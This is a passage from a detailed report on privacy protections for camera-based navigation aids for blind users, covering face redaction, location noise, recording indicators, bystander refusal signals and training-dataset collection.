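Even when a detector finds a face, the software may cover it badly. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a number called sigma sets how far the averaging reaches. If sigma is small, much of the face's structure remains visible.

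Buettner and colleagues tested this by giving a face recognition program an original crop of every face and asking it to match each redacted face to its original. After a light blur, with a sigma of 4% of the crop's width, the program's top match was correct for 50% of faces in their own recordings and 57% in the public dataset. After a heavier blur, with a sigma of 30% of the blurred region's longer side, it was correct for 4.0% and 3.3%. In the public dataset, 20 of the 37 faces still matched correctly after the heavier blur were ones the system had failed to cover at all.

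The test makes matching easier by giving the attacker the original picture, which real attackers rarely have. In a more realistic version, the program had to match each face to a picture taken five frames later. It matched 3 of 118 blurred faces, but only 22 of the same faces without blur, so the result reflects how small and unclear the faces were more than the effect of the blur.

Other attacks could work better. The program was trained on clear faces, and Buettner and colleagues did not test software trained to undo blur or to recognise people from context. Blurring mixes information about a face rather than removing it, and each video frame holds a slightly different mixture, so an attacker may be able to combine them. The researchers' system therefore paints number plates solid white. The same treatment would suit bank cards and name badges, where recovering a few characters is enough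 to cause harm.

Some tools replace the face with an AI-generated one, which looks more natural and preserves more information about posture. Buettner and colleagues ran software that marks joints and facial points on the redacted pictures and scored how well the output agreed with the originals. Pictures with blurred heads scored 54 out of 100, and those with synthetic heads scored 80. The software could still estimate head direction fairly well in both cases, with a typical error of 5.4 degrees after blurring and 3.3 degrees after replacement, so a device that blurs faces might still be able to tell its user that someone is facing them.

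People can still be identifiable after software replaces their faces with natural-looking synthetic ones. The recognition program matched 6.2% of faces after replacement with Buettner and colleagues' method, which starts from a heavily blurred head, and 64.9% after their reproduction of an earlier method called LDFA. LDFA missed some faces, but the program still matched 57.8% of those it replaced. Synthetic faces also create a problem specific to visual assistance. A helper who receives the altered picture may tell the user that a young man is smiling at them, when both his age and his smile came from the software.

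### Five ways to reduce a picture

Blurs, masks and synthetic faces all leave the rest of the person visible. *How important are faces for person re-identification? (2020)* examined software that recognises the same person in different images, and found that blurring faces had a "surprisingly small" effect on its performance. The software evidently relies heavily on clothing and build. Someone with several days of face-blurred recordings could still recognise a man by his large dog and trace his morning route.

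Two other methods reduce detail across the whole picture and don't depend on a detector. One is to store the picture at very low resolution. Buettner and colleagues cite research in which people could not recognise unfamiliar faces once the eyes were ten pixels apart. In the small grey frames of the running example, the eyes of someone a metre away are about seven pixels apart. However, Buettner and colleagues warn that acquaintances or software may still recognise faces despite a size limit.

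Low resolution also removes detail that an assistive device could use. *Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging (2024)* compared defocusing the whole image with withholding only the number plate. An object detector scored 0.69 on the original images, 0.61 with the plate withheld and 0.25 with the whole image defocused. AI Guide Dog, however, predicts turns from 128-pixel frames, so the loss depends heavily on what the user needs to know.

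The other method is to store only a list of what the phone detected, such as "bicycle, two metres, eleven o'clock, 08:41", and no pictures. This hides everyone's appearance, but it also prevents developers from finding out why the phone mislabelled a pushchair as a bicycle. The list has to stay this simple because extracted data can also include embeddings from a face recognition model, which identify people very well.

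| Method | What it hides | What it leaves | Cost to the assistive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | Facial features, where the detector finds the face | Clothing, build, gait, place, traces of the face | Expressions, some accuracy about head direction |
| Solid mask | Everything under the mask | Clothing, build, gait, place | Expressions, most clues to head direction, anything masked by mistake |
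| Synthetic face | The original features, if the generator does not reproduce them | Clothing, build, gait, place | Invented ages and expressions |
| Very low resolution | Small print, most faces beyond a couple of metres | Build, outline of clothing, gait, large shop signs | Reading, small or distant obstacles |
| List of obstacles | How people and places look | Times, routes, whether someone was with the user | No new questions about the scene, no way to investigate errors |

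Gait is easier to recognise at 30 frames a second than at two. None of these methods affects sound, and a clip with every face masked may still contain a companion's voice and name. A developer investigating why the device missed a kerb doesn't need the audio, so the phone should discard it before saving the clip.

For a missed kerb, the phone can also crop the frames to the ground ahead and cover any remaining faces with solid masks. For a question about a sign, it can send only the sign. Cropping removes bystanders' faces, clothes and companions from the image, and it works even when a face is in shadow.

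### Trusting a mask that the user cannot see

A blind user can't check whether a blur has missed a card number, so they have to trust the app. If the app is wrong, redaction may increase the risk, because the user shares a picture they would otherwise have kept private.

For *Understanding Emerging Obfuscation Technologies in Visual Description Services* (2022), Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck interviewed blind and low-vision people about software that would find and cover private content in the images they send for description. According to a University of Washington course page, participants wanted control over what the software covers, and their ideas of privacy varied with culture and context. One said that "everyone has their own definition of privacy and what they want hidden".

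A serious objection to fully automatic redaction is that it can hide information the user needs to share. If a user asks a helper to read the expiry date on a bank card, an app that always masks cards would make the call pointless. But this objection applies only to the user's own information. It is no reason to let the user decide for a stranger in the background, so a sensible app would let the user uncover the card for one request and leave bystanders' faces covered.

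In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, Das, Firuj and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of filter blind people prefer for covering sensitive content in pictures. They held one-hour video calls with 20 people aged 20 to 31; 14 were totally blind and six could detect some light. A researcher described 20 pictures aloud, two from each of ten categories, including children, nudity, medical conditions and identity documents. On scales of 1 to 7, participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each picture with family, friends and strangers, rated four kinds of filter, and then rated their comfort again with their preferred filter applied.

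The team, which included a blind researcher, explained the filters by comparing them to sounds. Blurring is like a bad phone line on which the listener can tell that someone is speaking but can't make out the words. Pixelation, which turns an area into large squares, is like a call that keeps breaking up. A solid mask is like the beep that covers private information in a recording. For content-based filling, the team instead gave the example of a person in a forest whom the software replaces with more forest.

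Participants generally liked pixelation least. For identity documents, the median score was 7 for blurring and 2 for pixelation. No filter was preferred for every category of picture, and for pictures that showed other people's identities the differences were too small to be reliable. Filtering made participants more comfortable sharing pictures in every category and with every audience. For sharing pictures of children with strangers, the median comfort score rose from 4 to 6.75. For identity documents it rose only from 1 to 3, so most participants still would not have been comfortable sharing them with strangers.

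These comfort ratings may not reflect how well a filter protects privacy, because participants assumed the filter had worked. They also preferred blurring for bank cards and passports, although a solid mask is safer. The sample was small and young, and the researchers chose the pictures, so the results are more useful for deciding how to explain filters than for choosing one. An app could offer "hidden completely" for documents and explain why.

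Das and colleagues describe earlier systems that handle checking in different ways. One lets users delegate the covering to a trusted sighted person, who sees the original. *Designing Accessible Obfuscation Support for Blind Individuals' Visual Privacy Management* (Zhang, Stangl and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that works with a screen reader. According to Das and colleagues, its users struggled with unclear feedback and with how much they had to keep in mind. *Trying to Piece It Together* (Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) examines how blind people might detect the software's errors themselves.

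An app can tell its user what it covered so that the user can check the result. "I covered two faces and one card" is more useful than "your photo is safe", because a user who knows that three friends are at the table will notice that the count is one short. The phone can also run text recognition on the finished picture and announce any digits it can still read. If a different detector finds a face that the first one missed, the app should hold the picture back and offer to crop it. None of these checks proves that all identifying detail is gone, so the app shouldn't say that it is.

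### Google's face redaction

The most prominent commercial attempt at redaction is in Google's first camera glasses with its Gemini assistant, which go on sale on December 10. When a wearer asks Gemini about something in view, the system is meant to redact the faces of nearby people before Gemini receives the image. Shahram Izadi, who leads the product, announced the glasses' privacy features on November 12 in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026).

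The redaction does not cover photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to a CNN report that KSL carried as *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. A wearer can therefore still film a stranger's face and post it online, which is what most people fear from camera glasses. The redaction keeps Google's AI from analysing bystanders' faces when somebody nearby asks it a question, for example about a menu. It leaves their clothes, build and companions in the image.

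*Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the other protections. Google keeps the images out of the user's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting. It encrypts data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or the cloud. Directional microphones are supposed to focus on the wearer's voice. A sensor blocks the camera if someone covers the recording light, which the next section describes. The glasses do not yet use Private AI Compute, Google's more strongly protected system for cloud processing.

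Pogorelec points out that Google says only that the glasses are "designed to" provide face redaction, voice focus and tamper detection, and advises organisations to test these features before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Without a published miss rate, a buyer can't tell whether the redaction performs more like EgoBlur on posed video or EgoBlur in traffic. The location of the redaction also matters, because if a server does it, the unredacted face has already left the wearer's devices. eWeek's *Google's Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*, published before the November announcement, noted that Google had not documented how the glasses, the phone and the cloud would divide the work.

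Several of the rules particularly affect disabled users. Wearers need a Google account for people aged 18 or over, which excludes blind people under 18. Google Play bans apps that use the glasses for real-time facial identification, presumably including apps that recognise only friends who have agreed to it. The store also bans social live-streaming. It is unclear whether this covers a video call to a volunteer, so developers should ask Google before building that feature. A blind wearer who asks Gemini whether the person opposite looks friendly may get a poor answer because the redaction removes the face.

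Google told CNN that it has no plans to add face recognition. It is studying ways to alert people when glasses are nearby and to restrict the camera in certain places. A wearer might get around a location restriction by putting the phone in flight mode, and enforcing it would require the glasses to process more location data.

### Adding noise to a location

A few points in a location log are enough to single out its owner. To prevent this, software can report a random position near the true one. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) shows how to choose that position so that the amount of protection can be measured.

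The phone reports a random position z instead of the true position x. It draws z with a density of (ε²/2π)·exp(−ε·d(x,z)), where d(x,z) is the distance between the two points. The density is highest at x and falls exponentially in every direction. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes it fall more slowly, which spreads the reported positions more widely and protects the user better.

To draw a point, the phone picks a random compass direction and a distance r with probability density ε²·r·exp(−ε·r). The factor r is included because a circle's circumference grows in proportion to its radius. Multiplying the density by r and integrating over all distances gives an average error of 2/ε.

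The guarantee is that, for any two possible true positions, the chance of getting a given reported point from one is at most exp(ε·d) times the chance of getting it from the other, where d is the distance between them. With ε = ln 4 / 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre, the ratio is at most 4 for places 200 metres apart. For places 20 metres apart it is at most 1.15, so the report gives almost no evidence of whether the user was in the eye clinic or the café next door. For places two kilometres apart the ratio can reach a million, so the report can reveal the district.

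Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, translate the guarantee into an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. If the attacker knows that the user is in one of two equally likely places, they can pick the right one from a single report with probability at most exp(ε·d)/(1 + exp(ε·d)). At this setting, the limit is 53% for places 20 metres apart, barely better than chance, but 80% for places 200 metres apart, which few people would consider private.

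The reported position is off by 2/ε on average, or about 289 metres, and one report in twenty is off by more than 680 metres. Only about one report in 440 is within ten metres of the true position. Turn instructions based on these reports would usually refer to the wrong street, so guidance has to run on the phone, using the exact position.

Oya and colleagues think the method suits weather forecasts better than searches for nearby places. To limit an attacker to a 60% chance of guessing which of two places 200 metres apart the user is in, the average error has to rise to a kilometre. An app can recover some usefulness by requesting information for a wide area and selecting what it needs on the phone. Andrés and colleagues found that the extra data this requires was negligible in most cases. A navigation app could download a map this way without revealing which street the user is on.

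Noisy positions are also accurate enough for some stored statistics. A developer who wants to know which parts of a city people walk in could collect one noisy point from each of several thousand users and count the points in squares three kilometres across. The noise would move some points into a neighbouring square, but the overall pattern would remain. *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability (2020)* adapts the method to road networks, which would suit counts by street better than a method that may place points where nobody can walk, such as in a river.

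### Why repeated reports undo the protection

Each new report gives the attacker more information about the location. Andrés and colleagues show that n reports with independent noise guarantee only as much privacy as a single report with n times the ε. At the setting above, one report can make one of two places 200 metres apart at most four times as likely as the other. Two reports from the same spot raise that limit to 16, and five raise it to 1,024.

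The attack needs no special skill, because random errors cancel out when averaged. If an app sent one noisy position from the user's front door every morning for a year, the average of the 365 points would typically fall about 16 metres from the door. Even with one report a month, the average would typically fall within about 90 metres. Adding fresh noise to each of the 3,600 GPS readings from the hour's walk would hide very little, because the readings from any one minute come from a stretch of about 43 metres and can be averaged too.

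The phone could choose one false point for the user's home and send it every time. Averaging the reports then wouldn't reveal the home, but an identical point each morning would still show that the user keeps returning to the same place. The method also doesn't help with a route that keeps changing. Andrés and colleagues suggested adding noise to a whole set of positions together, but left this for later work.

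Noise also can't stop an attacker from combining a noisy location with what they already know. Andrés and colleagues give the example of someone known to be at an airport. If the noisy point reveals the city and the city has only one airport, the attacker learns the exact location. The same applies to a blind user known to attend an eye hospital in a region that has only one.

Developers often don't need to know where users were. The phone can calculate how far the user walked and how many obstacle warnings it gave, send those two totals once a week, and delete the route. Adding noise to locations is worth considering only for statistics that depend on location. The app should then limit the total number of reports it sends about each user, because each report weakens the privacy guarantee.

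## Telling bystanders and letting them refuse

Masking faces and deleting frames protects bystanders even if they don't know a camera was there. Many would still like to know, and some would want to refuse. A recording indicator can alert them with a light, sound or other signal that a camera is capturing. To refuse, they need their own signal that the device is built to comply with. Without one, a person who notices the camera can only walk away or argue with its user.

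### What people make of a recording light

Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online hate, studied whether the public understands it. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

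Soares doesn't describe the sample or the method, and the meaning of the 61% depends on both. If participants saw a close-up of the lit glasses and had to explain the light, the study measured whether people know what it means. On the street, people also have to notice the light. If half of 200 passers-by notice it and 39% of those understand it, only 39 people know that a camera is recording. HateAid also has a stake in the result, since its *Big Brother is watching* announces a criminal complaint against Meta and several retailers and calls for a ban on sales of one model.

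Other surveys suggest that HateAid's figures are plausible. In a survey by the website Security.org, only 20% of US adults were very confident that they could recognise camera glasses (reported by ConsumerAffairs, 2026), and 85% favoured a law requiring a visual indicator (Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, 2026). Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, commissioned telephone interviews with 1,164 people in May and June, and 82% called clearly visible marking of recordings important (*Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*, 2026).

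German authorities disagree about whether the light on Meta's smart glasses is visible enough. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the federal network regulator considers it recognisable and so sees no basis for a ban at present, while Hamburg's data protection authority reached the opposite conclusion. Hamburg's test report calls the light "nicht gut erkennbar" (not easily visible), according to Nicolaus's later article, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (2026). The light is hardest to see outdoors, where navigation devices are mostly used, and in direct sunlight, as the headline of TechRadar's *Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight* indicates.

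None of these sources measured how many passers-by notice a light on a real street. *Seeing the Recording*, an online study at TU Wien in Vienna, shows people short videos of social situations and asks about different indicators. But its introduction tells participants that the study is about indicators and suggests turning up the screen brightness, so it cannot show what people notice when nobody has told them to look. A device maker could measure this by having a user walk past 50 people with the device's light on, while a colleague further along asks each of them whether they saw a camera and whether it was running.

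People who want to film secretly have also found ways to cover or disable the lights. TechNode (2026) writes that Chinese online shops reported selling more than 5,000 stickers made to cover them, and that the glasses maker Rokid announced a plan to respond after videos of unsuspecting flight attendants and pedestrians appeared in its user community. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) describes a hobbyist who charged $60 to alter Meta's glasses so that the light stayed off. Meta said it was acting against such services and updated its software to disable the camera when someone tampers with the light. TechRadar reports that tests of the update confirmed that covering the light no longer works. These measures make secret filming harder, but they don't help a passer-by who mistakes a working light for a reflection.

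### Sounds, housings, labels and phone alerts

An app on a chest-worn phone could notify bystanders by blinking the flash beside the rear lens between frames, but there are other ways to notify them. The assessments in this table are design judgements, not test results.

| Notice | Range and legibility | How someone could defeat it | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | A few metres; weak in sunlight; useless to blind bystanders | Cover or disable it | Little, apart from some battery use |
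| Sound | A few metres; less in traffic | Mute it | Masks street noise, draws attention |
| Distinctive housing | Across a street, if people know the design | Buy a different device | Conspicuous all the time, even when the camera is off |
| Printed label | About six metres in large capitals | Remove it, or wear a false one | May disclose a disability |
| Radio message to nearby phones | Tens of metres, through walls; only people with the right app | Switch it off | May reveal the user's presence to strangers |

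Sound is better for alerting bystanders to single events than to continuous recording. One shutter click per frame would mean 7,200 clicks an hour, which could make it harder for blind pedestrians to hear traffic. A short sound when the phone saves or sends a picture would be bearable, and it would alert people nearby at the moments that matter most to them.

*Die Zukunft des Sehens* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that HateAid's petition asks for smart glasses that people can recognise as such. A recognisable housing would help more with glasses than with a chest-worn phone, which people can already see. A label could tell them what the phone is doing, but it would have to be short. Someone with normal sight can just read letters nine millimetres high from six metres away, and about eight capitals of that size fit across a phone, enough for "CAMERA". A pedestrian walking briskly towards the user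 has less than three seconds to read it.

Phone alerts can reach bystanders who aren't looking at the device. Slashdot's *'Zuckoff' App Detects Meta Smartglasses, as Meta Plans Camera-Free Version* (2026) describes an app that warns its user when Meta's glasses are nearby, but their presence doesn't mean they are recording. A chest-worn phone would be hard to detect at all, because every other phone in the street gives off similar signals. Its navigation app would have to broadcast a message, and manufacturers would have to agree on a format that other phones could read.

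An indicator also needs a clear meaning. A light that stays on throughout the walk shows that the camera is running, but not whether anything is being kept. Bitkom wants the debate to distinguish capturing, processing and storing. The distinction is real, although Bitkom's members have a commercial interest in it. Most people don't recognise the existing light, so learning a different colour for each activity would be hard for them. A printed word for the running camera and a sound for each saved or transmitted picture would need less explanation.

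### Bystanders who cannot see the camera

Blind bystanders cannot see the lights and labels meant to tell them about recording. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 90 visually impaired people, 50 of them completely blind, and 96 sighted people about twelve situations involving phones, smart glasses or security cameras. In every situation, 70–90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell when a camera was capturing them. Most sighted respondents said they could tell at least sometimes, except when the camera was in glasses.

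The visually impaired group answered in early 2021, before camera glasses were common. The researchers also discarded answers they judged unreliable, such as those of a visually impaired person who claimed to detect cameras in every situation. Discarding these answers may have raised the percentages slightly, but it can hardly explain such a large gap.

Zhao and colleagues then interviewed 16 of the visually impaired respondents for 60 to 90 minutes each. Six listened for shutter sounds, but camera users can mute these, and they are hard to hear in a noisy place. Eight relied on people mentioning the camera. Some with low vision could spot a phone from the way its owner held it, but five found glasses much harder to recognise. One blind participant said that even if someone promised to stop filming, "there's no way for me to verify that".

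Nine participants wanted a device to alert them discreetly to nearby cameras, by sound or vibration. They suggested a phone, watch, wristband or necklace. Several did not want to carry or pay for another gadget, and one would spend a few dollars but not hundreds. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the alert should also tell people whether they are in the picture, because a blind person who knows only that a camera is nearby cannot easily step out of its view.

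It is hard to warn only the people in the camera's view, because a Bluetooth message travels in all directions and reaches people behind the user as well as those in front. A phone with more precise radio positioning could work out whether its owner is in view, but most people would need an app and suitable hardware. A less specific message, such as "camera in use within about 20 metres, pictures not saved", would still alert blind bystanders, who cannot see an indicator light.

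Seven participants expected people to ask before capturing them on camera. Twelve were more tolerant when the camera user had a disability, but five objected to assistive cameras in very sensitive places, and six objected to keeping them on around the clock. One participant wanted a program that could find a stall or sink in a public toilet, while another thought a cane was enough for that. Designers cannot assume that blind bystanders will accept every use of a camera by another blind person.

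### Notice that reveals a disability

The most reassuring label for a chest-worn phone might be "navigation aid for a blind person", because people show goodwill towards assistive cameras. But it would also reveal the disability to everyone on the street, including people who might take advantage of it. Someone with low vision who chooses not to carry a cane would no longer be able to keep the disability private.

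One participant in Zhao and colleagues' interviews said that if she wore camera glasses in a public toilet and someone felt awkward, she would say, "I don't want you to feel weirded out", and explain that she was blind. Others hoped that assistive cameras would become ordinary enough that nobody would judge their users. Blind users also unintentionally give more notice than sighted people, who can film silently, because a screen reader speaking through the phone's loudspeaker may announce that the camera has started.

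A radio message creates a greater risk than a printed label. Anyone within range could receive it, even through a wall, and software could log it automatically. If the message contained the words "blind user" or the name of a navigation app, a stranger with a receiver could find blind people, note when they pass and perhaps follow them. A fixed identifier would allow this even if the message didn't mention a disability. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that technology that tells bystanders who is using a camera may invade the user's privacy.

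A better message describes the camera without mentioning its user. A tourist translating signs and a blind pedestrian could both send "Camera on, pictures not saved", if it was true for both. If other camera apps used the same wording and changed their radio identifiers every few minutes, the message would reveal little about a person's health. But if only assistive apps used it, people would soon take it as a sign of disability, despite the neutral wording.

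Neutral wording on a label loses some goodwill because it doesn't explain why the user needs the camera. Some users will prefer to explain so that people leave them alone, especially at the door of a venue that bans camera glasses. The maker could supply a neutral label as standard, along with an explanatory one that the user can swap in. A card would let the user explain the device to a security guard without telling everyone nearby.

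### How a bystander's signal reaches the camera

Noticing the camera does little to help someone who objects to it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders would have to learn about the recording and then approach the wearer to ask them to delete it. Fortune (2026) mentions other methods people have tried, including software, physical tricks and jokes about singing Disney songs, and warns that not everything works.

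Researchers have tried to build ways for bystanders to refuse without a conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. I-Pic, from 2016, sends frames to a cloud service for anonymisation, so it adds delay and fails without a connection. An assistive device built this way would have to upload pictures of the street to protect the people in them. Cardea, from 2018, recognises people's faces and looks up their registered preferences, so anyone who wants to avoid face recognition must first submit a face.

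BystandAR, from 2023, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to guess who is taking part in a conversation and who is a bystander. It protected bystanders 98.1% of the time in tests with two people at two metres. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou object that the wearer paying attention to someone doesn't mean that person has consented. If the wearer asked a stranger for directions, the system could leave the stranger's face uncovered. The system is also a poor fit for blind users, because many ask strangers for directions and their gaze may not show whom they are addressing.

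BystandARIA, an earlier system by Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, has the bystander carry an LED that blinks a signal the camera can decode. The system recognised the signal 85% of the time on average and 80% at four metres, the longest range tested.

BLINDSPOT improves the LED method and adds two others. All three run on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, which finds and tracks faces at 30 frames a second. When the phone receives a refusal, it matches the signal to a face and blurs that face before saving or sending the video.

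The hand gesture is a swipe across the face from the bystander's left to right. The software tracks points on the hand and measures how far the palm has moved in the last 300 milliseconds, relative to the width of the face. A swipe the other way removes the blur. The bystander needs no equipment but must know the gesture and be willing to make it in public.

With the LED method, the bystander wears a small light on the torso that transmits 18 bits by switching on and off. Six bits mark the start, eight carry the request and four let the phone check for errors. The phone searches for the light only in an area below each face, which saves computing power. At one bit per frame, the message takes 0.6 seconds.

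The radio method uses a tag with Bluetooth and ultra-wideband, which can measure distance and direction precisely. Bluetooth carries the request. The phone then takes 15 ultra-wideband readings, averages the last three and calculates where the tag should appear on the screen. If that point falls on or close to a face, the phone links the tag to that face until it can no longer detect the face. Some recent phones contain ultra-wideband chips, so the method could eventually work without a separate tag.

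| | Hand gesture | LED | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander carries | Nothing | A cheap light | An expensive tag |
| Longest working range | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Correct at 3 m, normal indoor light | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct at 10 m, normal indoor light | Does not work | 85% | 95% |
| Correct with six people moving about | 82.5% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Typical delay | 0.2 s | 0.65 s | 2 s |

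Al Aaraj and Markopoulou repeated each test 20 times per person. A method that succeeds in all 20 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 14%, so the small differences between methods mean little. There is stronger evidence that the LED works less well in bright light. Its accuracy at ten metres fell to 65% outdoors on what the researchers call a sunny day. They measured 1,000 lux there, but direct sunlight usually reaches tens of thousands, so the LED may do worse on a bright street.

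Because of the delay, a bystander who sends a radio request from ten metres away while walking towards the user will be less than six metres away when the blur appears, after about 60 unblurred frames. The gesture takes effect much faster but works only within three metres, which the bystander reaches about a second and a half before the two meet.

In a trial with five people, four preferred the radio tag because nobody could see them using it. But some wanted to check on the screen that the camera had received their request. A bystander on the street can't do that, so the camera's phone would have to send back a confirmation, perhaps as a vibration.

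### Preventing false refusals

Someone else could send a signal on a bystander's behalf, for instance to uncover a face that the bystander wanted hidden. BLINDSPOT therefore checks that the face and the source of the signal are at the same distance from the camera. The phone estimates the distance to the face, and to the hand or LED, from how large each appears. For the tag, it uses a radio measurement instead. It rejects the signal if the two distances differ by more than 10%.

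This stops a person close to the camera from waving on behalf of someone far behind them. It works less well against a person standing beside the bystander, because at three metres the phone allows a difference of 30 centimetres. In the test with six people moving about, 9.2% of gesture trials accidentally produced a change that nobody had requested, while the LED and the tag produced none. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou leave to future work attacks that imitate or replay the LED or radio signals.

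A designer can reduce what an impostor gains by making it harder to unblur a face than to blur it. The device could blur a face in response to any plausible signal, since a mistaken blur rarely harms anyone, and could require the person to agree in conversation with the user before unblurring it.

### Defaults, crowds and children

BLINDSPOT's demonstration begins with the bystander's face visible and blurs it on request. That protects only people who notice the camera, know the signal and send it in time. If the phone covered every face by default in anything it saved or sent, most people would never need to signal. Someone who wanted to appear clearly in a photograph could tell the user. Face detectors miss some faces, so this default would reduce the need to refuse but not eliminate it.

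With eight people in view, the phone could no longer analyse frames as fast as they arrived, and a busy crossing easily has more. Failed requests also add up. If 200 people each sent one refusal in an hour and the device acted on 90% of them, 20 people's refusals would have no effect.

Children are less able to refuse. A small child may not understand the camera, know a gesture or carry a tag, and a parent's tag would hide only the parent's face. The distance check may also reject a genuine request from a child who does carry a tag. If the software expects an adult face, a face 15% smaller appears to be about 18% further away, which is outside the 10% tolerance for the LED and the tag. Children's faces should be covered in saved pictures even if nobody signals a refusal. Software misjudges ages, which is another reason to cover everyone's face.

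The signals also work only on cameras whose makers support them, and manufacturers have no common standard. A man who buys stickers to hide a recording light won't install software that lets women blur themselves. Laws or app-store rules could require ordinary products to support the signals, but modified devices would still bypass them. A tag sold as protection from "cameras" could therefore give its owner false confidence, while restricting only people who use compliant devices, including disabled people.

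The phone in the running example might have to capture more to obey these signals. At two frames a second, an 18-bit LED message would take nine seconds, and the gesture software would never get two frames within its 300-millisecond window. Both methods would need the full 30 frames a second, or 108,000 in the hour instead of 7,200. The radio tag could work with fewer frames, but BLINDSPOT's face detector needs a face about 20 pixels across, which is more than the small grey frames provide even at one metre. The phone would therefore have to examine everyone's face more closely to honour refusals, even though people have little reason to refuse a device that keeps no pictures.

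### Refusing without blinding the user

Switching off the camera is the simplest way to honour a refusal, but it is dangerous in a navigation device. Suppose a quarter of the 200 people on the walk refuse, and each refusal stops the camera while that person approaches from ten metres away. The user would lose guidance 50 times, for nearly four minutes in total, and always with somebody directly ahead. A malicious person could also use the refusal signal to disable a blind pedestrian's obstacle warnings in the middle of a road.

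A refusal should therefore work like the restriction suggested for hospitals and changing rooms, which blocks storage and transmission while obstacle detection continues. It can also block face recognition and any description of the person's appearance. The phone would still warn the user that somebody is in the way, but unlike a white cane, it would capture an image of that person to do so.

Some bystanders will still object to any analysis of their image, or doubt that the phone deletes the frame, which they have no way to check. The maker should explain that the device briefly processes their image even if they refuse, and should not advertise refusal as making people invisible to it. But letting every passer-by block that processing would make the device useless in the places where its user most needs it. An independent test of the app would address doubts about deletion better than a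 switch that endangers the user.

Refusals are harder to honour during remote help because the video has to leave the phone. A helper can usually guide someone around obstacles with faces blurred, so the app can honour a refusal without ending the call. If the app can no longer blur faces reliably, for example in a dense crowd, it could stop the video and switch to the phone's own obstacle warnings. It should tell the user immediately and let them override the change in an emergency.

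For a chest-worn phone that stores nothing by default, a spoken request and a large button may be enough. When somebody objects, the user presses the button, and the phone deletes any clip saved in the last few minutes, cancels unfinished uploads and blocks new ones until the user turns them back on. Obstacle warnings continue throughout. The phone should then say "recent pictures deleted, nothing is being sent" so that both people know what has happened, but only if it is true. If a picture has already gone to a server, the app has to request its deletion there and tell the user whether the server confirmed it.

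## Collecting and releasing a training dataset

A bystander who objects to being recorded by a chest-worn phone can ask its user to delete the last few minutes, but the user can't delete the video used to train the phone's path-finding model. Someone filmed that video months earlier, perhaps in another city, and other laboratories may have copies by now.

### Why a dataset is riskier than the device

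The phone in the running example analyses 7,200 small grey frames an hour and can overwrite each one after about five seconds. Someone recording training video for it at 30 frames a second, as AI Guide Dog's recorders did, would collect 108,000 frames an hour. If the video is high definition, it contains about 1,900 times as many pixels as the frames the phone analyses in the same time. Faces, name badges and letters that can't be made out in the small frames are easy to see in the training video.

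Teams tend to keep the original images for years because they may later want to train a model that reads signs. If the app logged a position with each frame, the data also shows roughly where every passer-by was standing. Copies accumulate on training servers, in backups, at the company that labels the images and in every laboratory that downloads them.

People also find new uses for the footage. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that their released videos could help researchers study pedestrian behaviour and help cities plan pavements and evacuations. The pedestrians in these videos just happened to walk past, and someone who is glad to help a blind person avoid a collision may not want to be in a study of how people cross roads, let alone in a training set for face recognition. CNIL notes that training AI was not the primary purpose of recordings made with smart glasses, which raises a legal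 question that a later section covers.

A team can reduce these risks by recording and keeping less. *SANPO* (Waghmare, Wilber and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset of 701 outdoor recordings, each about 30 seconds long, made to train navigation aids. People labelled 18,787 frames by hand, and software extended the labels to 93,981 more. The researchers scored models out of 100 on how well their outlines of kerbs, pavements and other things overlapped the correct ones. A model trained only on the hand-labelled frames scored 46.5, and one trained on all the frames scored 46.0. This suggests that a team could delete most of the near-duplicate frames. It doesn't show that recording fewer streets would be enough, because the extra frames came from the same videos.

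SANPO also includes 1,961 computer-generated recordings, which show no real people. A model trained on these alone scored 17.6, while one trained on an even mix of real and synthetic footage scored 48.1. This suggests that synthetic footage can supplement real footage but not replace it, though simulators may have improved since 2023.

### Who makes the recordings

The eight people who recorded AI Guide Dog's dataset were imitating blind people. Imitating a slow walk doesn't reproduce years of experience with a cane, or the way a blind person aims a camera, so the dataset can hardly show "how visually impaired individuals navigate urban environments", as Jadhav and colleagues say it does. Many projects leave blind people out even earlier. Zandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 39% of projects involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design.

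Simulation has one privacy advantage, in that it doesn't expose any blind person's home, clinic or daily route. Blind people who record their own footage take on that risk and can't easily check what the footage shows. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 3,670 hours of first-person video, lets the people who wore the cameras review and redact their own recordings. A blind person would need a sighted person to look through the footage, and that person would then see anything private in it. The soundtrack is also a risk because screen readers can read private information aloud, as Das and colleagues point out.

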